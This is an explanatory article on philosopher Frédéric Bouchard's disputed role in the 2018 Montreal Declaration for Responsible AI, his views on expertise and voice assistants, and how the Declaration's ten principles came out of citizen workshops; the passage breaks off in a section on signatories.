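# Frédéric Bouchard and the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI

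## Who is Frédéric Bouchard, and what part did he play in the Montreal Declaration?

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles for AI. It has no legal force. The Université de Montréal published it with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, on 4 December 2018 after more than a year of work and consultation, according to the university's announcement, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018). In *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, the university describes the declaration's aims as developing an ethical framework for AI, guiding the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and opening a national and international forum for discussion.

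Frédéric Bouchard is a philosopher of biology at the Université de Montréal and dean of its Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The organisers' own lists and credits for the Declaration do not include him, and point instead to another philosopher, Marc-Antoine Dilhac, as an initiator. However, some descriptions of Bouchard call him one of the initiators.

### Career and philosophy of biology

Bouchard earned his first two degrees at the Université de Montréal, then completed a doctorate in philosophy at Duke University in 2004 and a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Toronto in 2005, according to a biography from CIRANO, a Montreal research centre. By 2008 he was back in Montreal and winning teaching awards from his faculty and the university. He was the first holder of the university's ÉSOPE chair of philosophy from 2014 to 2016. In 2014 and 2015 he also directed an interuniversity centre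 for research on science and technology and was president of the Canadian Philosophical Association. In December 2015 Acfas, the French-language learned society, elected him president for two years. He served as the university's deputy vice-rector for research, discovery, creation and innovation before becoming dean on 1 June 2017.

Bouchard studies the theoretical foundations of evolutionary biology and ecology. His main idea in this area concerns fitness, the quality that natural selection favours. Biologists usually measure fitness by reproductive success, roughly the number of offspring. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, a 2008 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Bouchard treated that number as a stand-in for how well a living system copes with its environment. He proposed another measure, which is how long a lineage persists compared with its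 rivals.

Clonal plants show why the difference matters. A grove of quaking aspen can consist of thousands of stems growing from a single root system. The grove has reproduced thousands of times if each stem is a new individual, but if the stems are parts of one plant, it has only grown, and counting offspring misses its success. Ecosystems are a harder case because they have no obvious offspring to count, yet some hold together through disturbances that break up others. In *Darwinism without Populations* (2011), Bouchard concluded that evolutionary theory should give survival more weight relative to reproduction. Boulders also persist, so a defender of this view has to explain which kinds of persistence count as evolution. The explanation presumably has to involve variation among living systems and the effects of their traits.

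Bouchard was still dean when he testified in the Canadian Parliament on 23 February 2026, according to openparliament.ca (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Whether he still holds the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed. His answer concerned recommendations that he said the government had announced but not enacted. He had chaired a federal advisory panel on the research support system, whose 2023 report is known as the Bouchard Report (Council of Canadian Academies, *Frédéric Bouchard, C.Q., FRSC*, 2025). That report is about research funding and is separate from the report on the Declaration.

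### The Forum of November 2017

The Declaration began at a conference, the Forum on the Socially Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence. The Fonds de recherche du Québec and the Université de Montréal initiated an international meeting on the social effects of AI, according to *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the part of the Declaration's report on its method. Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design at the university, directed the public consultation with Dilhac.

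Dilhac and Abrassart explain the reasoning behind the meeting. Algorithms had guided medical decisions since the 1950s, for example in emergency-room triage and in predicting heart attacks, and even then people had to ask whether a human made the final decision and who answered for a mistake. By 2017, there was far more data, computers were more powerful, and algorithms that learn had arrived. Public awareness had also changed, in a way they call both late and sudden. They expected values to conflict. Intelligent surveillance might improve public safety but restrict civil liberties, and a device that pushes people towards healthier habits might improve their well-being but erode their autonomy. They did not think ranking the values in advance could settle such conflicts, and they wanted a framework that people would build together.

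Dilhac and Abrassart attribute the proposal for a declaration with public participation to the university's organising committee, which wanted to use the meeting to launch the work. The committee had a recent precedent in the 23 principles for AI that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had produced earlier in 2017 after a three-day conference at Asilomar in California. More than 1,200 researchers signed them. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist and pioneer of deep learning, took part in that conference and then sat on the scientific committee of the Montreal Forum, so at least one person in the group knew such a declaration at first hand. The Montreal organisers added months of consultation with citizens to this model.

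The Forum took place on 2 and 3 November 2017 at the Palais des congrès, Montreal's convention centre. *Forum AI responsible* (2017), the Ville de Montréal's event listing, lists topics including cybersecurity, the accountability of algorithms, privacy, health care and the planning of intelligent cities. The organisers wanted to create a public space for thinking about AI and its social impact, and to interest and inform decision-makers, industry and politicians. They also wanted to promote work across disciplines and sectors, which they regarded as essential to developing AI ethically.

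At the close they presented the preliminary version of the Declaration, a short draft built on seven values. They had kept it simple so that the public could interpret it and add to it. On the same day, 3 November, the university launched "co-construction", the process in which citizens and interested groups would discuss and amend the experts' principles.

### Was Bouchard an initiator?

Bouchard was not on the Forum's scientific committee, where an initiator of the Declaration would most naturally appear. Its ten members were Louise Béliveau, Bengio, David Décary-Hétu, Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, Dilhac, Marie-Josée Hébert, Gregor Murray, Doina Precup, Catherine Régis and Christine Tappolet. Béliveau and Hébert came from the university's central administration, and Hébert represented the vice-rectorate for research, Bouchard's old office.

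A second committee, with nine members, wrote the preliminary version. Bengio, Dilhac and Tappolet sat on this one too, with Guillaume Chicoisne, Vincent Gautrais, Martin Gibert, Pascale Lehoux, Joëlle Pineau and Peter Railton. Bouchard was not on this committee either, although it included several philosophers, among them Dilhac and Tappolet from his department and Railton from the University of Michigan.

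The Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* gives the longest set of names. It lists Dilhac as leader of the development committee, followed by a management team of four, a scientific team of fourteen and eighteen consulted experts. Bouchard is not among them. His absence is stronger evidence that he was not involved because the list is very inclusive. The consulted experts include a vice-rector, a patient coordinator and a doctoral student, and another 21 people are named for helping to organise and run the events, one of them simply as "citoyenne", a citizen. Deans were not excluded either, since Lise Gauvin, dean of the university's School of Public Health, is listed as head of the evaluation of the process and its impact.

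The final report's credits list even the translators and the artistic director, but again not Bouchard. The first entry is Dilhac, as "instigateur du projet" (the project's instigator).

Lists of this kind often leave out people who mattered early on, so they should not be treated as complete histories. These deserve more trust than most because of an exchange that Dilhac and Abrassart describe. During the consultation, members of the public challenged the team over who was writing the Declaration, and the two professors replied that a project asking for transparency in AI owed the public more transparency about its own process. Leaving out a founder who was also a sitting dean would have been inconsistent with that reply.

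Other institutions also name Dilhac. *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a profile in the AI section of the OECD's website, describes him as the project's instigator in 2017 and the chair of its scientific committee. *Portrait of Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute where he is an associate member, credits him with instigating the co-construction process. These profiles are weaker confirmation than they look because they share whole phrases, so they probably draw on one biography, which Dilhac may well have supplied. He also directed the writing of the report whose credits call him the instigator. Still, the university published that report, and its website also describes him as the project's leader. No account from the organisers names anyone else instead.

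The best argument that Bouchard played a part starts from a gap in Dilhac and Abrassart's account. They trace the Forum to two institutions and the Declaration to an organising committee, but at that point they list the members of the scientific committee. The organising committee may have been a wider group. There may also have been conversations in the university's offices before any committee existed, and records of who took part in such conversations are rare.

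Some of the planning for the Forum could have started while Bouchard was still deputy vice-rector. He moved from the vice-rectorate to the deanship on 1 June 2017, five months before the Forum, and an international conference takes months to plan. The image on the city's event listing is stored in a folder for September 2017, so the preparations were already public by about then. Two of the four people on the project's management team, Isabelle Bayard and Anne-Marie Savoie, worked in his old office. He also knew the other organiser, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, having sat on the board of its society and culture branch from 2012 to 2015.

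But all of this shows only that Bouchard had the opportunity to contribute. He had left both bodies by the time the Forum met, and a former colleague's work on the project is not evidence that he worked on it too. Many other people at the university could claim links just as close.

His biographies do not help the case, though their silence needs some care. The one from CIRANO contains nothing later than his appointment as dean, so it may predate the Forum, and in that case it could not have mentioned the Declaration. Beauregard (2022), in *Le rapport de confiance entre citoyens et experts*, introduced him to the audience of a talk with a list of his posts and boards. The Declaration is not on it, but the notice is short. The CCA biography of March 2025 is the more telling. It has room for his French and Quebec honours, for his chairmanship of Quebec's national library and archives, for his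 advice to governments and for his seat on the board of Mila. A founding role in a well-known declaration on AI ethics would have fitted easily beside these, and it is absent. (The seat at Mila connects him with Montreal's AI institutions in 2025, which says nothing about 2017.)

Evidence that he took part could still exist in the Forum's programme, in the university's news from 2017 and 2018, or on Acfas's pages, since his term as its president ran into 2017. The university also put videos of the Forum online, as it announced in *“Responsible AI Forum” Conference and kick-off of the co-construction process* (2017). Frédéric Bouchard is a common name in Quebec, so a mention without his title could refer to somebody else.

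Such a find would prove different things depending on what "initiator" means. If it means that Bouchard originated the idea, the evidence is against it. The credits attribute that role to Dilhac, and Bouchard sat neither on the committee that prepared the Forum's scientific content nor on the one that drafted the text. The claim may have come from confusing the two men, since "a philosophy professor at the Université de Montréal started the Declaration" is true of Dilhac and would sound right about Bouchard. This explanation is a guess, but it assumes less than the idea that Bouchard was an unrecorded founder.

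He may instead have supported the project as a university officer, by finding money or staff or by encouraging the people who did the work. This is plausible because he held a position in the vice-rectorate and then became dean of the faculty that includes the departments of philosophy and computer science, where Dilhac and Bengio taught. However, no document yet shows that he gave such support.

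Speaking for the Declaration as dean would be the easiest of these roles to establish. A welcome address at the Forum or a quotation in a university press release would be enough. Bouchard does speak in public on related subjects, and the talk that Beauregard announced was about trust between citizens and experts, but that does not count as speaking for the Declaration. Even a welcome address in November 2017 would show only that the dean of a large faculty greeted a conference that other people had organised.

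## What has Bouchard said about AI, expertise and the humanities?

Bouchard has said little in public about AI. He made his one developed argument about it, which concerns voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, in a December 2020 talk and an interview that followed. He has also made a few passing remarks about AI in his work on research funding. He has said much more about experts and when people should rely on them.

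General web searches turn up no statement from him on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic risk from AI, but they can easily miss statements in newspaper archives. It is unclear whether he has discussed AI as chair of Quebec's national library and archives (BAnQ) or of Érudit, a digital publishing platform that the CCA biography also lists him as chairing. The subject could well have come up, because both institutions hold a great deal of French-language text, which AI developers want for training.

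### Voice assistants

In December 2020 Bouchard gave an online talk called "Science and Society" to the Canadian Immunization Conference. He then discussed it with Nahlah Ayed, the host of the CBC programme *Ideas*. An article about the talk and discussion, *How 'Alexa' is threatening society's trust in scientific expertise*, appeared on 28 January 2021.

Bouchard gave the example of someone asking a voice assistant for a chocolate chip cookie recipe. They get one immediately, without seeing the website it came from or being able to know why the algorithm chose it. Bouchard worried that this encourages people to "delegate our judgment" to the algorithm.

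He didn't object to delegation in general, since nobody has every answer and everyone relies on other people. But when a person answers, the listener usually has some clues for judging the answer. A professor, for example, holds a post at a university that the listener may know something about. A voice assistant gives an answer without any of those clues.

Bouchard also argued that, since everyone knows humans are biased, people who assume algorithms are less biased may come to trust computers more than other people. He thought this feeds a general distrust of humans that eventually reaches scientists. He said he was less worried about the credibility of science than about attitudes towards the people who produce it.

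The point about missing clues is convincing, although cookies are an easy case because the cook can check the answer by baking them. A parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe for a newborn can't do that. The claim about distrust is weaker because it is about cause and effect across whole societies, and the article offers no evidence that people who use voice assistants trust scientists less. The effect could even be the opposite, if bad answers from Alexa made people trust their doctors more.

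These remarks also predate ChatGPT by nearly two years. Chatbots can now explain their answers and link to sources, which restores some of the clues Bouchard found lacking, at least for users who follow the links. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Bouchard's own remedy in 2021 was to ask a friend or relative for the recipe. He hoped people would come out of pandemic isolation wanting to trust each other again.

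His other remarks on AI are much less substantial. When Sean Speer interviewed him about the Bouchard Report for the podcast *Hub Dialogues*, Bouchard used AI as an example to make a point about how governments organise themselves. He said that Canada's AI and quantum strategies happened to sit in the same ministry, then imagined a separate strategy for food security. Farms increasingly use algorithms to become more efficient, so the people in charge of food and of AI ought to talk to each other, but he thought the government lacked the means to make that happen.

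The same is true of his February 2026 testimony to the House of Commons science committee. He named Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Donna Strickland as examples of the kind of excellence that peer review recognises (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). He also listed support for Canada's "cultural and digital sovereignty" among the possible purposes of new research programmes.

On the weekend after the Forum, *Le Devoir* quoted Bouchard, as president of Acfas, on research funding rather than AI. In *Les chercheurs veulent croire en de bonnes nouvelles* (Roulot-Ganzmann, 2017), published in the newspaper's research supplement of 4 and 5 November, he called for more federal money for research and pointed out that Canada's spending on research and innovation had fallen from 2% of GDP in 2001 to 1.6% in 2016. The supplement also had an article on AI in Montreal, for which the newspaper interviewed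 Pineau and Precup from the Forum's committees.

### When to rely on an expert

Bouchard told Speer that he became interested in expertise through his own research. Working between philosophy and biology made him wonder how people from different fields manage to work together. That led him to ask what an expert is and which roles experts can legitimately play in society.

He has returned to these questions for years. The subtitle of *Expert et société* (2015), an editorial he wrote with François Claveau for the Acfas magazine, places society between distrust of experts and dependence on them. *Le Devoir* published a shorter version that August. He and David Montminy wrote a chapter on why and how to defer to scientific experts in *Experts sciences et sociétés* (2018), a collection edited by Claveau and Prud'homme. Beauregard's notice for Bouchard's December 2022 lecture on the subject doesn't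 include the argument, so Bouchard's account of trust has to come from his other work.

In *The Roles of Institutional Trust and Distrust in Grounding Rational Deference*, Bouchard (2016) started from the premise that the world is too complex for anyone to investigate climate change, genetically modified crops and immunization alone. People therefore have to rely on others for much of their knowledge, and they need reasons to rely on particular people rather than others. Finding those reasons is difficult because people who need an expert usually can't check the expert's answer themselves.

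One well-known response comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose work Bouchard cites and Guay (2018), in *Essai introductif*, discusses. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

- the arguments that rival experts give
- how many other experts agree
- what qualified people think of the expert, including formal credentials
- signs of interests or bias
- the expert's track record

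This list helps explain what bothered Bouchard about voice assistants, since a single unexplained answer provides almost none of this evidence. A regular user might learn how often the device is right, but only on questions where its mistakes are noticeable.

Bouchard puts more weight on institutions. The title of his 2016 paper gives institutional distrust, as well as trust, a role in rational deference. One possible reading is that science deserves confidence partly because scientists are organised to doubt each other. A citizen can't check a vaccine trial, but can know that competent people who weren't trying to be kind have looked for mistakes in it. This reading is a guess from the title, though it fits how he has defended peer review since.

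In his testimony, Bouchard called peer review imperfect but the best available way to judge research. He was wearing a cast for a recently torn Achilles tendon, and he told the committee that he wanted advice from an orthopaedic surgeon and would get a second opinion from another orthopaedic surgeon, not an engineer. The comparison works well for judging the quality of research but less well for choosing its goals, because a patient and a surgeon already agree that the patient should walk again, while taxpayers and researchers may disagree about what research is for. Bouchard partly allowed for this by saying that reviewers need clear criteria and well-designed programmes, which he treated as separate from the reviewing.

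Bouchard's clearest statement of what experts owe in return is that they should advise and leave the decisions to elected politicians. In the 2020 talk he objected to politicians saying "I believe in science", because it makes science sound like a personal choice and suggests that everyone must pick a side. The public may also start to think that scientists are making the decisions. He preferred politicians to say that they had asked scientists for their best assessment and then decided for themselves.

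At a hearing in February 2026, Bouchard acknowledged the limits of his own role and knowledge. Jagsharan Singh Mahal, a Conservative MP, asked whether he accepted responsibility for how the government was carrying out his panel's advice. Bouchard said no, because he was not the minister. He also told another MP that parts of her questions about tax credits and intellectual property were beyond what he knew.

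He also thinks experts should work with the public. He told Speer that professors now develop both problems and solutions with cities and community groups, rather than handing down a truth they have worked out at the university. But he said more of his professors had become afraid to give interviews or use social media because they expected ideological opponents to attack them.

The strongest objection to this account is that people sometimes have good reason to distrust experts with excellent credentials. *When is it rational to distrust scientists* describes the case of Love Canal, a working-class American neighbourhood built on a chemical waste dump, where scientists repeatedly assured the residents that their homes were safe. The study concludes that the residents' distrust was warranted, because the scientists were either being irrational or working from different values. Hugh Desmond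 argued more generally that because collective decisions can easily harm people of low status, they can justifiably distrust high-status experts when they aren't confident that those experts have their interests at heart.

This is a serious problem for the clues in Bouchard's 2021 interview. A university post is decent evidence that someone is competent but much weaker evidence that they care what happens to you, which is why more credentials would not have helped the people of Love Canal.

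Bouchard has no documented direct reply to these arguments. His distinction between advising and deciding offers a partial reply, since it leaves choices about values to people whom voters can remove. But values also affect the advice, for example when a scientist decides how much evidence it takes to call a house unsafe. His remarks about working with communities address this problem better, because residents who take part in an investigation can challenge such choices early.

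Bouchard did answer a related challenge from Speer, who asked whether peer review holds back new ideas and cited Katalin Karikó, whose work led to mRNA vaccines but whose peers had sidelined her for years. Bouchard disagreed, saying that peer review's record was extremely positive on average and that the better criticism was that it can't support every kind of research a society needs. That is a reasonable defence of peer review as a policy, but it is less useful to people like the Love Canal residents, who have to decide about one case without knowing whether it is an exception.

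### The humanities and research across disciplines

Most of what Bouchard has said about the humanities and social sciences comes from his work for the federal panel, which consulted nearly 1,000 people. He told the committee in 2026 that Canada's funding system was efficient and well managed but fragmented and underfunded. The health research council answers to one government department, and the councils for the natural and social sciences answer to another. Researchers whose work spans more than one council's field have trouble finding support, and he blamed the design of the grants, not the people who run them.

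Bouchard told Speer that he had struggled to get funding himself as a philosopher who worked mostly with biologists, because he was not enough of a philosopher for one side or enough of a biologist for the other.

The panel's main proposal was to create the Canadian Knowledge and Science Foundation. It would fund research across disciplines, international collaborations and "mission-driven" research, where the government or a community sets the problem. The existing councils would continue to fund projects that researchers propose themselves. Bouchard argued against merging everything into a single agency, saying that Britain had tried this and ended up with more administration. He expected the new foundation to work partly as a signal. If it announced a call for research on food security every year for five years, only people already in the field would apply at first, but others would then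 see how their work could contribute.

This is also his main argument for the social sciences. Adapting to climate change takes economists and sociologists as well as engineers and hydrologists, and a government that wants to be more efficient needs to employ social scientists. He told Speer that Canada had valued research for saving lives or making money and neglected other kinds, including research on whether a society is just. At the 2026 hearing he agreed with a fellow witness that the humanities and social sciences were very important for problems that are not only technological.

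This argument from usefulness suits economists better than historians, since it is hard to see what a scholar of ancient Greece would do in a mission on food security. Bouchard's second argument covers such scholars. He told the committee that research driven by researchers' own questions in every field is the foundation for training talented people and for innovation. He said this was as true of graduate students working on the Peloponnesian War as of Nobel laureates working on solar neutrinos, and warned that reform must never come at the expense of such research.

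## How was the Declaration written, and what do its ten principles ask?

The preliminary version had a short preamble and one sentence for each of its seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Its wording appears in the project's June interim report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Bilan des délibérations* (2018). The sentence on justice mostly lists kinds of discrimination that AI development should try to eliminate. The one on knowledge calls for critical thinking and for protection against propaganda and manipulation.

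Dilhac and Abrassart distinguish values from principles. Well-being and autonomy are values, and the matching principles are to increase well-being and to respect autonomy. The consultation aimed to test the principles on concrete cases and to produce policy recommendations.

### The workshops

From February 2018 the team ran two main kinds of workshop. Citizen cafés lasted three hours, took place in public libraries and were open to anyone. After a half-hour introduction to AI and its ethical problems, people sat at tables of six to ten, each with a facilitator. They had a booklet with the seven principles, a glossary and examples of possible recommendations. They stayed at one table to discuss the issues in more depth, instead of changing tables as people do at an ordinary "world café". The full-day workshops, in Montreal and Quebec City, included more experts and interest groups and set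 aside the afternoon for recommendations.

Each table started from a scenario set in 2025. Between February and May, the team used 18 scenarios about health, smart cities, education, policing and the courts, and work. In one, Olivier's phone tells him that one of his 126 "digital twins", people whose health data closely match his, has depression. In another, a fridge nudges a family towards healthier food, and the family and its insurer have to divide the savings.

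Participants first wrote down ethical problems on sticky notes, then discussed them and voted with coloured stickers for the most important. Next, they proposed measures for Quebec to adopt between 2018 and 2020. Finally, they wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper announcing one of their measures, which made them think about who would have to carry it out.

Two philosophy students also ran looser two-hour cafés outside the libraries. At the Maison d'Haïti in April 2018, secondary school students and retirees discussed a smart fridge. They talked about cooking as a relationship between people, with a "touch of love" that a machine might remove. No other group discussing the same scenario had raised this, which supports the organisers' belief that different people notice different problems.

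The usual figures for the whole process are about 15 workshops and more than 500 participants, but the dates are less clear. In their final report, Dilhac and Abrassart write in one place that the workshops ran for three months and in another that they ran from February to October. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable had already given both figures in its June report for February to April alone, so the autumn sessions should have raised the totals. The team probably reused the June figures and changed the dates. Dilhac later told a parliamentary committee that there had been over 20 public events in eight months, according to openparliament.ca, but he may have been counting other kinds of events too.

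Men and women took part in nearly equal numbers, though Dilhac and Abrassart's chart of men and women adds up to only 227 people, less than half of the 500. They write that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were aged 19 to 34. Participants worked in fields ranging from public administration and teaching to health care and transport, and 34% of those who answered chose more than one sector. University networks reached many of the people who develop or use AI. The libraries' local efforts did the most to bring in the general public.

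### The logistics company

Participants at one table in Montreal spent a day discussing Zéro Carbone Logistique, an invented company with 3,000 employees and a green reputation. To stay competitive, the company has to use AI and robots to sort parcels, plan routes, drive and do paperwork. This could eliminate 1,000 jobs and turn another 1,000 into work alongside robots. Nabila, a founder, proposes a data-processing venture with a web giant that could rehire many of the workers. Jean-Raymond, the union representative, objects that such companies underpay people who spend 15 hours a day preparing data. He would prefer a cooperative, but the investors want the deal with the web giant, which is quicker.

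Nearly ten researchers and experts discussed this case, along with one citizen who had already attended a library workshop. They asked whether AI's productivity gains could pay for the transition if companies avoided tax. They also asked whether workers could refuse to hand over know-how that might help to automate their jobs. The votes were spread quite evenly, so the group combined its ideas into three problems:

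- A few technology giants have too much power, which prevents a fair sharing of AI's benefits and keeps out newcomers such as cooperatives.
- People treat technological change as inevitable and urgent, which leaves no time for an informed democratic debate.
- Society hasn't defined the common good in this transition, or decided how far companies, the state, unions and schools are responsible for it.

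The table made more than ten proposals. On its front page, dated 18 February 2020, a permanent committee of several ministries announced four programmes: an insurance fund of 2 billion paid for by AI's productivity gains, an agreement with colleges and universities to update their courses faster, support for cooperatives of self-employed workers, and 10 billion over five years for digital literacy.

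These are serious ideas, but they don't settle which deal Nabila and Jean-Raymond should take. The exercise was to propose measures for Quebec, so the table moved from one company's dilemma to public policy. The full scenario also pushed it in that direction, because the two colleagues wish they had asked a public service for advice earlier but didn't know whom to approach. Dilhac and Abrassart praise the table's institutional creativity, though the scenario already implied that a public body was missing.

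Eight citizens at a table in a library were more independent. They discussed a scenario in which barriers reserve fast lanes for self-driving cars. They added their own principle, security, and also prioritized the unfair treatment of poorer neighbourhoods and the loss of spontaneous travel. Dilhac and Abrassart note that debates about self-driving cars seldom cover justice, well-being and autonomy.

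Responsibility was the top priority across all the tables, followed by autonomy and privacy. Participants at every table wanted new legal provisions, independent bodies to manage AI, and training for everyone.

### Online answers, written briefs and the autumn sessions

People could also answer 35 questions online, five for each value, or send in a written brief. *Rapport de la coconstruction en ligne et des mémoires reçus* (Gibert, 2018) reports that 83 people answered the questions, 17 of them English-speaking, and that several knew a lot about AI. A very large majority opposed letting autonomous weapons kill people, but one respondent asked why not, if the weapon could make a better decision than a human.

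The briefs dealt more with wording. One asked for the justice principle to mention social justice and equal human dignity. Another called the statement that developers should work against risks too weak, and argued that they should answer for the results. Quebec's professional order of engineers asked for AI systems to have shut-off mechanisms from the design stage.

The autumn sessions were smaller, according to Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *La coconstruction de l'automne 2018* (2018). On 9 October, 26 people met in Paris to discuss democracy, the environment and work. Participants at the democracy table were given a scenario in which a fake video of a president spreads two weeks before an election. They proposed that a body independent of the government label news red, yellow or green for reliability. They preferred professional standards to a law because they worried about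 free expression. The team also held a discussion with a coalition of cultural organisations and had graduate students write practice policy briefs on problems that citizens had raised. These sessions contributed mainly to the policy recommendations.

### From seven values to ten principles

Dilhac and Abrassart say there was no formula for choosing the final principles. The drafters used the results of the consultation and tried to cover the main problems, balance the values and keep the set coherent. They divided justice into two principles, stopped treating knowledge as a separate principle and added three more. The table summarises the final text, the *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, 2018).

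| Principle | What it asks | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | AI must help the well-being of all sentient beings to grow. | Preliminary version |
| Respect for autonomy | AI must respect people's autonomy and aim to give them more control over their lives and surroundings. | Preliminary version, plus most of "knowledge" |
| Privacy and intimacy | AI and data-collection systems must not intrude on people's privacy and intimacy. | Preliminary version |
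| Solidarity | AI must be compatible with bonds of solidarity among people and generations. | New |
| Democratic participation | AI must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and subject to democratic debate and control. | "Democracy", plus explainability |
| Equity | AI must contribute to a just and equitable society. | "Justice" |
| Diversity inclusion | AI must be compatible with social and cultural diversity and must not narrow people's choice of lifestyle or experiences. | "Justice" |
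| Prudence, or caution | Everyone involved in developing AI must try to foresee harm and take steps to avoid it. | New, from the workshops |
| Responsibility | AI must not reduce human responsibility for decisions. | Preliminary version |
| Sustainable development | AI must be compatible with strong environmental sustainability. | New, from the workshops |

The Declaration moved the content of "knowledge" (critical thinking, digital literacy and the clause against propaganda) to "autonomy", which makes sense because misinformed people have less control over their lives.

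Participants also suggested a principle of explainability, so that people could understand an algorithm's decision and respond to it. The drafters put this under the principle of democratic participation. When AI makes a decision that affects someone's life, its creators must be able to understand the process, and the person affected must be able to understand the reasons. Gibert mentions "publicity" among the new principles, but it isn't one of the final ten. An earlier draft may still have had a separate principle for these matters, but this is a guess.

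The workshops suggested dividing justice into two principles, one against discrimination and another for sharing AI's benefits. The final text divides it somewhat differently, putting both under equity. The diversity inclusion principle is more about pressure to conform, profiles that trap people, and monopolies.

The origin of the solidarity principle is the hardest to trace. Dilhac and Abrassart don't list it among the new principles the workshops suggested, and Gibert links it to justice. The principle does reflect something participants wanted, since one clause says that AI should not replace people in duties that require good human relationships. Dilhac told the parliamentary committee that other documents lacked this principle.

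The ten principles contain 62 numbered clauses, and the project added 35 policy recommendations. Some clauses are very specific. For example, users should easily be able to tell whether they are talking to a chatbot, only humans may make the decision to kill, and AI development should not encourage cruelty towards robots that resemble people or animals.

### The judge and the algorithm

Dilhac and Abrassart classify one of the scenarios as a parole decision, although the judge is choosing a sentence. In it, Sylvia, 29, learns that her partner Jean has cheated on her. She hacks his fridge, which sends his grocery list to a shop, and removes his peanut allergy from its settings. Jean eats a prepared meal containing peanuts and ends up in hospital.

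An algorithm estimates an 80% chance that Sylvia will reoffend within two years, and recommends two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It uses her job, friends, relationships, remorse and criminal history, which includes hacking her mother's pill dispenser. It also compares her with similar past cases. The judge gives her probation instead, on condition that she join a new rehabilitation programme. The programme has no past data, so the algorithm can't take it into account.

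The responsibility principle supports the judge's right to do this. If time and circumstances allow, a human must make the final decision when it affects someone's life. Only humans can be responsible for such a decision, so the judge would also have to answer for a prison sentence and couldn't blame the algorithm.

Several other principles limit how the court may use the 80% figure:

- **Democratic participation:** Sylvia should get an explanation of the main factors in language she understands, because the number alone doesn't justify anything.
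- **Equity:** The system must not reproduce social discrimination, which is a real danger if her job and friends indicate her social class.
- **Privacy and intimacy:** Harmful uses of AI must not intrude on people's thoughts and emotions, and scoring remorse may well be such a use.
- **Diversity inclusion:** AI must not lock people into a profile, and the text mentions justice as a field where this matters especially.

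The last of these comes closest to the judge's reasoning. The 80% figure comes from people who went through older programmes or none, so even if it is accurate for them, it may be wrong for someone in the new programme.

But Jean's well-being matters too. If the new programme doesn't work, about four in five offenders like Sylvia would offend again, and her last offence could have killed him. The principles specify who must decide and what explanation Sylvia should get, but not which sentence is right, so a judge who considered the same explanation and sent her to prison could also have complied with them.

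For conflicts like this, the final text doesn't rank the principles, but one can carry more weight than another depending on the circumstances. People must interpret them coherently, and generally one principle stops applying where another starts. For example, democratic participation requires AI research to remain open to all, but prudence supports restricting access to an algorithm if misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety.

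The rule is less helpful when both sides have a strong claim. Dilhac told the committee that privacy may count for less in medicine if using the data improves patients' health and each person consents. But consent removes nearly all of the conflict. Dilhac and Abrassart describe a harder case, in which a medical app could cure serious diseases more effectively by using data that people hadn't agreed to share. They say society as a whole must make such choices, which doesn't help a hospital that has to decide now.

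### Who took part and who set the terms

An obvious objection is that the participants chose themselves, since a free library workshop mostly attracts people with a spare afternoon and some interest in AI. Experts also wrote the first seven principles, the scenarios and the final text, and ethicists had to tell participants which of their arguments were known to be wrong or biased.

Dilhac and Abrassart reply that they wanted reasoned answers rather than an opinion poll, and that they wanted experts to support the discussion without deciding for citizens. Experts joined the tables as citizens, partly to reduce the authority their knowledge gave them. Dilhac also told the committee that experts alone can't settle ethical dilemmas in a diverse society, and that the public won't trust AI without a say in it.

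This is a good defence of the workshops as a source of ideas, but a weaker one of the "strong democratic legitimacy" that the organisers wanted for their recommendations. They themselves said groups should be as diverse as possible in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. The workshops did well on gender, but most participants were young and well educated, and the published profile of participants gives no figures for ethnic origin.

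The organisers also used a mathematical argument from Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If three people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. Dilhac and Abrassart admit that discussion breaks the independence condition, but they argue that well-run discussion makes each person more likely to be right. But the tables weren't all voting on the same question, and the argument works only if there is a right answer, which is doubtful for choices between values such as health and consent.

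There is also a more specific reason for concern, which is that two changes between the reports made the participants' demands milder. In June, the team wrote that most participants wanted a human to make the final decision. In December, it wrote that they wanted this only when fundamental interests were at stake. The June report also mentioned "more coercive" legal measures to limit companies' influence, which the December report left out. The autumn sessions might explain these changes, but those sessions were small.

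But participants did change the content. The seven original principles didn't mention the environment, and concerns raised in the workshops led to a new principle about it.

None of these documents shows Bouchard taking part in the consultation or framing the principles. He isn't among the nine people who wrote the scenarios. The list of workshop participants includes a Serge Bouchard but not Frédéric, though it names only people who agreed to be listed. His view of experts as advisers resembles the organisers' view, but no source connects him to their approach.

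## What has the Declaration changed, and what do its critics say?

The Declaration has attracted several hundred signatories and some research money. There is very little evidence that it has changed how anyone develops or uses AI, though hardly anyone has looked for any.

### Signatures

Any citizen or organisation can sign the declaration on the project's page, Montréal Declaration's *I sign the Declaration*. In early April 2026 the companion list, Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, had 306 organisations. A copy from 2024 or 2025 had 277, so organisations were still joining more than five years after the launch.

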